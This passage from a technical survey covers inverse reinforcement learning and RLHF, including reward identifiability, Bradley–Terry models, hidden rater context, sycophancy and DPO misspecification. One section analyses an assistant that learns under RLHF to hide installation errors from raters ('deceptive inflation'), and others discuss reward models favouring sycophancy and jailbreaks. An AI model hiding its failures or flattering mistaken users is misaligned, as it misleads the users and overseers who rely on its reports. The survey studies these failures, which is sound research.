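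These results measure inferred rewards as well as predicted actions, as the theorem requires. They are consistent with the theorem because the labelled examples supply the normative assumptions. The method needed many examples, and the main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states in each. With 80 tasks, performance on the harder robot problem fell from 78% to 50%. Where the labels didn't cover the states a robot might reach, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the robot could exploit.

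Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the inferred reward approaches the probability-weighted average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour. The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the behaviour the method is later applied to, so it still requires a form of realizability, now as an assumption about the training set. This is easy to satisfy in a simulator, but with people, researchers have to find tasks where the true reward is known and assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

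Economists sometimes rely on less prior knowledge. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition under which one known policy with an expected reward of zero in every state is enough to identify the whole reward function. For example, if leaving the shop without a drink is worth 0, purchases can show what coffee and tea are each worth instead of only the difference between them. But this assumes that the rule that turns rewards into choices is correct. If the rule leaves out habit, assuming that buying nothing is worth 0 gives precise but wrong values for coffee and tea.

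### Fitting bias and preference together

Other recent work estimates both biases and preferences from behaviour, but considers only a narrow class of planners. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model has several planners that share one reward but plan different numbers of steps ahead, and a network sets each planner's weight in each situation. The assumption that every planner seeks the reward excludes most of the degenerate pairs.

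The model predicted 65% of actions in new episodes of the crossing task, compared with 55% for a standard IRL method, and 72% on the highway, compared with 63%. The inferred rewards differed little from the standard method's. The correlation between them was about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, not much lower than between repeated runs of the same method. The standard method may have had the rewards about right, or both methods may share an error. Predictive accuracy can't show which. Plain imitation, which uses no reward, predicted actions better than either method, at 69% for the crossing and 79% for the highway.

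Kim, Jeong and colleagues also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaire scores. In the highway task, people who scored higher for impulsivity changed their planning depth more when close to another car, after the researchers adjusted for task score. The crossing task gave only weak evidence of a similar pattern. This comparison is a useful check on the inferred planner because it uses evidence other than the behaviour, but it doesn't test the inferred reward.

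Inferred preferences can be checked directly when the true preferences are known. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) does this in simulation, where its estimates approach the true preferences of a chooser who follows the model. This shows that the method works when the model is correct. For real people, the researchers chose the form of the utility function from 526 candidates, based on how well it captured the way people choose and predict others' choices.

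Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used language models as subjects because they could tell the models what to value. They gave the models 24 profiles with different priorities for their own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment, and had them play three games about cooperation. They then fitted a behavioural model that allowed for discounting, short-sighted planning, repetition and random lapses. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, and a behavioural model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently predict play.

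This comes closer to testing recovered preferences than most studies of people do. But when the inferred preferences differ from the instructions, the inference may have failed or the language model may not have followed its instructions, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

Pooling data from many people helps only with errors that differ from person to person. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model person $i$ as pursuing a reward with weights $\theta^*+\epsilon_i$, where $\theta^*$ is the true weights and $\epsilon_i$ is that person's error. Behaviour depends only on the sum, so if every customer overvalues the drink next to the till by the same amount, that amount looks like part of $\theta^*$ unless a further assumption excludes it.

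A learner could instead intervene. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and who misperceives some of the results. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. They behave exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 60% and 80% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can never tell the two people apart.

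That particular mistake doesn't change the order of the options. The perceived gap is $(u-v)$ times the true gap, where $u$ is the chance of perceiving a success after a real success and $v$ is the chance of perceiving one after a real failure. The order reverses only if $v > u$.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, but someone who is already confident in it and has a strong enough *confirmation bias* discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. After a large enough finite number of failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as they like. The test can't detect someone whose only bias is to overlook some real successes, because they see forced failures just as an unbiased person does. It also identifies only the type of bias, so the observer still has to work out what the person wants.

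### Telling the learner what counts as a bias

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which we might be able to give to a machine.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough to teach a learner roughly what a bias is. The learner can then make sense of psychology papers, fiction and other writing about biases. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, looks formally much like a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias. Without the right starting point, a learner would also treat a psychology paper as just more behaviour to predict.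 Language models have since learned to talk about familiar biases much as people do, which gives some support to the optimistic scenario, though not for cases where people disagree about what counts as a bias.

Limits on a person's mistakes, such as those that Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues set for each demonstrator, are normative assumptions too. A strict enough limit excludes the planner that always takes the worst option. But no limit can exclude the empty reward, or a reward for doing exactly what the person did, because the person's behaviour loses nothing under either.

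Another option is to ask the person. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) turn a model of someone's preferences into plain-language descriptions that the person can correct. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections improved predictions of held-out choices.

This shows that people know something about their choices that isn't in the record. But predictive accuracy is a flawed test of whether the corrections capture what people want. If the customer deletes "prefers the nearer drink" because it is only a habit, the model describes their wishes better but predicts their purchases worse. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

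Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he had an even better hand. Seeing her calculation would show which explanation is right, but only to an observer who can already tell what its parts mean.

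### Models trained on millions of choices

Psychology may already have enough data to model human behaviour without choosing a theory of it. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. They trained it on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026). According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than existing cognitive models, including on tasks outside its training data.

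Researchers dispute how much this reveals about the mind. Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and, according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), see reproducing behaviour as a sign of some underlying similarity to human thought. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Pirolli and several co-authors reply that Centaur is moving towards a model of "behavior sans cognition".

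The dispute matters less than it seems for inferring preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner a perfect model of behaviour, so even a flawless Centaur would provide only what their theorem already assumes. It could predict that the customer will take the nearer drink tomorrow, but it wouldn't show whether they would rather have tea.

Such a model could still be useful for learning a planner. In experiments that pay people for points, the reward is at least roughly known. A model trained on enough of these experiments could predict what people would do under each candidate reward, and a learner could compare those predictions with what someone actually did. This would be Shah and colleagues' known-reward approach, applied to real people instead of simulated ones. It would assume that the participants wanted the points, and that people make the same kinds of mistakes about their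 health or savings as they do about small payments in a laboratory.

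## Language models trained on human comparisons

Nobody can write down a reward that covers every answer a language model might give, so developers usually collect comparisons instead. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to many such choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which the observed behaviour is a choice between two answers, so it also needs a behavioural model of how raters choose.

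### From choices to scores

The standard behavioural model is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. The chance that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and its constant set to 1, so when two answers' scores differ by 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Developers fit the scores $r$ by maximum likelihood, which minimises the sum of $-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater picked and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

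The next stage looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this training and $\beta$ is now the weight of a penalty for moving away from it. If the policy can take any form, the solution is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a score advantage of 0.3 multiplies an answer's odds by about 20, so small errors in the scores can have large effects.

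The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive because it requires log-odds to add. If 73% of raters prefer the first of three answers to the second, and 73% prefer the second to the third, each preference has log-odds of about 1. The log-odds of preferring the first to the third must then be about 2, which means about 88% of raters must prefer the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cyclic preferences and raters who want different things as two common ways in which real comparisons violate the model's assumptions.

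### One score for several kinds of rater

Suppose a model suggests a beach, mountain or city holiday. 60% of raters rank them beach, mountains, city, and the other 40% rank them mountains, city, beach. A 60% majority prefers the beach to each alternative. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model's fitted score is 0.31 higher for the mountains than for the beach, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer the mountains to the beach, when only 40% do.

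The reason lies in what the fit matches. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a proof that goes back in part to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess tournaments in the 1920s. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developers draw answers for comparison. Setting the derivative of the expected log-loss with respect to each score to zero gives

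$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's average win rate against a random rival, even when they get individual pairs wrong. They also rank the answers by this average, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. The mountains win 40% of comparisons with the beach and all of those with the city, for an average of 70%. The beach wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so it ranks below the mountains.

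The ranking depends on $D$, as pseudo-true parameters generally do. The beach ranks first if city holidays make up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, and the mountains rank first if city holidays make up more. Adding a few paraphrases of the city answer can therefore change which of the *other* two ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but it still requires someone to choose a measure of similarity.

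Raters can also gain by misreporting. If those who like the beach claimed to prefer the city to the mountains, the mountains' average would fall to 40% and the beach would win.

The majority preferences in the holiday example form a consistent order. Now suppose that a third of raters rank the options beach, mountains, city, a third mountains, city, beach, and a third city, beach, mountains. Two thirds prefer the beach to the mountains, two thirds the mountains to the city, and two thirds the city to the beach. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a *Condorcet cycle*. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

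Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that answers can be scored in a way that agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. In their model, each rater ranks the answers by repeatedly picking the next one with probability proportional to its utility.

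This theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Averaged over all the raters the model could generate, those rankings follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The cycles appear because the number of answers grows while the panel stays fixed. For a fixed set of answers with different utilities, a large enough panel would almost never produce a cycle. The beach-and-mountains kind of disagreement is more worrying because adding raters doesn't remove it, and the fit gets the order wrong even without a cycle.

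### Information the reward model never gets

The holiday reward model could predict every choice if its inputs included each rater's group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context*, which they define as anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It can include who the rater is, what instructions they had, or a passing mistake.

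Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the raters are well off and lose 1 unit of value by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units per rater on average. But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so the Bradley–Terry score for mentioning it is $\ln(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ relative to leaving it out.

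Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. For example, if poorer students gained 2 instead of 20, the average would be $-0.4$, but every rater would make the same choices. Ratings on a common scale would reveal the difference, but they would also give more influence to anyone with extreme preferences. In some cases, hidden context doesn't affect the ranking, such as when it adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer.

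Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the input affects how people judge the answer.

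They tested this in 2023 on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward models were trained without labels showing which criterion applied. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
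|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of an answer's distribution, so it penalises answers that one set of raters would like and another would hate. The improvement came from this choice to penalise disagreement, since the averages of the distributions favoured harmful answers more often than the standard model did. Penalising disagreement helps against jailbreaks, but it would make the Pell Grant problem worse, because raters also disagree about the grant.

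The method detected the hidden context. In the version with normal distributions, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the two datasets.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also lack information that the AI system has. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites a case in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

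Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failed one costs 5, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. The rater sees only a log. When it is empty, they think there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so an empty log looks worth $-0.5$. If an installation succeeds only 20% of the time, the assistant's options are:

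| Behaviour | True value | How good it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Try, and show any errors | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −2.8 | 0.8 |

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the right-hand column, so it trains the assistant to try the installation and hide the errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant's behaviour makes the rater overestimate it by more. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, the assistant gives up real value to correct an unfavourable impression, for instance by cluttering its log with proof that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that when the situation fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

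A designer who knew exactly what raters believe could credit their feedback to the behaviour they thought they saw. In the example, this gives one equation:

$$0.9\,G(\text{untouched})+0.1\,G(\text{hidden failure})=-0.5.$$

The true values, 0 and $-5$, satisfy it, but so do $-1$ and 4, which make hiding a failure good. Other comparisons sometimes identify the true values. Lang and colleagues show that in some environments, if the designer knows the evaluators' beliefs, feedback determines the value of every outcome up to a constant, while in others no amount of feedback removes the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops the approach further but concedes that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely.

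Even raters who see everything the assistant did may misjudge how its advice will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and addresses it by simulating hindsight.

### Four answers to a mistaken user

Raters may also reward *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when biased comparisons produce a reward model that favours agreement. They pair every agreeing answer with every correcting answer, convert the agreeing answer's win rate in each pair into log-odds, and use the average as their measure of bias. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus the mean score of the correcting answers.

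In their counterexample, the model is wrong. Answers $a$ and $b$ agree with the user, and $c$ and $d$ correct the user. The language model produces these answers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which also determine how often each pair comes up.

| Pair | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Share of mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $c$ | 41.4% | −0.35 | 12.5% |
| $a$ and $d$ | 12.6% | −1.94 | 4.2% |
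| $b$ and $c$ | 35.6% | −0.59 | 62.5% |
| $b$ and $d$ | 98.0% | 3.89 | 20.8% |

The average of the log-odds, weighted by the shares, is $+0.316$, so by this measure the raters favour agreement. Within the groups, $a$ beats $b$ 49.1% of the time and $c$ beats $d$ 5.6% of the time. No scores can reproduce all six win rates, because majorities prefer $c$ to $b$, $b$ to $d$, and $d$ to $c$, which is a cycle.

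The best-fitting scores are about $-0.27$ for $a$, 0.02 for $b$, 0.15 for $c$ and $-0.28$ for $d$. On average, the agreeing answers score 0.066 less than the correcting ones. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would push the language model slightly away from agreement, even though the measured bias favours agreement.

Almost all of the positive bias comes from $b$ beating $d$ 98% of the time. Log-odds grow without limit as a win rate approaches 100%, but the fit depends on the win rates themselves, and its scores give $b$ only a 58% chance of beating $d$. The agreeing answers win 48.4% of mixed pairs, and the fitted scores reproduce that figure exactly. So the fit contradicts the data only if log-odds are the right measure of what raters favour. By a simple count of wins, the raters slightly favour correction, as does the reward.

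The two measures can also conflict when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose that 80% of agreeing answers have a 70% chance of beating any given correction, and the other 20% have a 2% chance. Agreeing answers then win 56% of the comparisons, but their average score is 0.10 lower than a correction's because the other 20% score far below the corrections.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias guarantees a reward that favours agreement even under misspecification. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the predicted win rates for mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

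$$\text{score gap}\ \ge\ \text{bias}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

In the counterexample, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the bias would have to exceed 8.8. The guarantee is useful only if the model fits fairly well and no comparison is very lopsided.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement in practice, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Part of the difference in scores may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions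 to produce the two kinds of reply.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and a language model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The problems so far have come from a wrong model of the raters. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, can fail even when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

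DPO trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy, $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solves for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. Every policy therefore has an *implicit reward*, and DPO adjusts the policy until its implicit reward best predicts the raters' choices. This takes much less computation than training in two stages. DPO doesn't help when raters disagree, because it contains no theory of whose preferences count, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

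The derivation assumes that the policy can give any probabilities to any answers. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can't set each probability independently, and its implicit rewards form a limited set $\mathcal R$. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that, with unlimited data, DPO finds

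$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $P_r$ gives the choice probabilities under reward $r$, and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times raters compared the pair. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the expressible ones, and the projection depends on how often each pair came up.

Their example has three answers, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Only differences matter, so the rewards might as well be 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $t$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to

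$$(e^t,\ e^{-t},\ 1).$$

It starts at $t=0$, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. The implicit rewards are $(\beta t,-\beta t,0)$. A negative $t$ ranks $a_2$ first and $a_1$ last, and a positive $t$ reverses the order. No value of $t$ gives the true order.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. Raters prefer $a_1$ by a margin of 1 in reward, so DPO sets $\beta t\approx1$ to match. With $\beta=2$, $t$ rises to 0.5. The probability of $a_1$ goes up from 33% to 51%, and that of $a_2$, the best answer, falls to 19%. The average reward drops from 1 to

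$$\frac{e^{0.5}+2e^{-0.5}}{1+e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}}\approx0.88.$$

Training has made the policy worse, even though the comparisons are accurate and unlimited and the policy started with a good chance of giving every answer.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, DPO would choose $t\approx-0.21$ and raise the average to 1.08. If more than about 65% of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, and the other two pairs are equally common, $t$ becomes positive. Two-stage training with the true reward would set $t$ to about $-0.33$ regardless of the counts, giving an average of 1.13.

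That comparison is too favorable to two-stage training because it assumes that the reward model has found the true reward. Reward models have a limited hypothesis class too. Suppose a reward model can only multiply an answer's length by a constant, and every rater ranks a 200-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 110-word answer last. The best-fitting constant is positive because the longer answer wins in two of the three pairs, so the model ranks the 110-word answer above the 100-word answer, contrary to every rater. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that every loss in a broad family, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can cause such failures when rewards are linear in fixed features. Two-stage training still has an advantage because its reward model doesn't have to be expressible as a policy.

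### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called *AuxDPO*. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each answer, so that the sum can match rewards the policy can't express. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the comparisons by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. The method therefore allows only offsets that wouldn't affect two-stage training.

For small changes to the policy, such offsets satisfy

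$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=0,$$

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. Adding an offset of this kind to the reward doesn't change which direction of movement improves the policy. In the example, the gradients for the three answers are 1, $-1$ and 0, so the condition is that $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same offset. The true reward then splits in only one way, apart from a constant added to every offset:

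$$(1,2,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The implicit reward has $\beta t=-0.5$, so $t=-0.25$ when $\beta=2$, and the average reward rises to 1.09. This is slightly below the 1.13 from two-stage training because the condition is only approximate, but the approximation improves as $\beta$ grows. The result no longer depends on the counts, provided raters have compared enough different pairs to determine all the reward differences. If they had compared only $a_1$ and $a_3$, the offsets could fit those choices at any value of $t$.

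The researchers measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a separate set of general comparisons, or on questions from MMLU-Pro itself. IPO and DPOP are two other variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on other data | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | – |
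| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

With UltraFeedback, DPO made the model worse at several subjects, including law, where accuracy fell from 27.3% to 23.6%. AuxDPO raised it to 34.5%. AuxDPO also usually did best in tests with two smaller models, although IPO did better in one of them.

The researchers also varied how many of the weights training could change. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was especially clear when training could adjust only the last layer or a small add-on to it. One would expect this if misspecification were the cause, because a policy with fewer adjustable weights can express fewer rewards.

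The theory doesn't fully explain the results, though. The practical version has two offsets per comparison, and a large model has many more weights than offsets. The condition on the offsets therefore has more equations than unknowns, and usually only zero satisfies it exactly. For large models, the researchers instead penalise violations within each small batch of data. This works well in the tests, but the offsets it finds aren't the ones in the theorem. The tests compared AuxDPO only with other forms of direct training, so they don't show how close it comes to training in two stages.

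### Modelling the raters, or dropping the score

AuxDPO assumes that all comparisons come from one true reward, so it would still rank the mountains above the beach. Other methods model how raters differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that let some raters be more consistent than others and models that give individuals or groups their own rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons, without retraining.

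Such models could suggest the right trip to each of the two groups of holidaymakers and mention the Pell Grant to a low-income student. But they still assume realizability, now for each person or type of person instead of the whole population. *In-Context Reward Adaptation*, for example, assumes that each type of person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in known features. A person who picks the more flattering answer out of habit would get a reward model that gives flattery a high score. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already have.

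Developers also need the right data to learn how raters differ. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. They may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each answer. One comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases. If each rater chooses twice, indifferent raters will contradict themselves about half the time, while those with strong preferences will almost always repeat their choice. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types, if the rewards have a suitable structure. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related result in which rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

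Someone still has to decide what to do when a single answer must serve everyone. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, drops the scalar score. It models the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, with no requirement that log-odds add up, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

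Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the original holiday example, this policy always suggests the beach, because the beach beats every alternative. Paraphrases of the city answer don't change that. In the example with a cycle, the policy suggests each holiday a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the policy mixes answers exactly when no answer beats all the others.

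Halpern and colleagues also report a guarantee about average reward. Suppose each rater's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the score difference multiplied by a large constant $\eta$. Without the KL penalty, the best possible average reward can be about $\eta$ times what RLHF achieves, or possibly more. For Nash learning the ratio is at most about $\eta/2$, and no method that gets one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller ratio. This is an improvement, but with $\eta=20$ the best possible average reward could still be about ten times what Nash learning achieves.

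The loss remains because comparisons don't record how much people care. Four fifths of the students prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, so Nash learning would leave it out just as RLHF does. Nash learning also treats the raters' judgments as correct. Raters who see only the log prefer an empty log to one with an error message, so an assistant trained this way would still learn to hide its failed installations.
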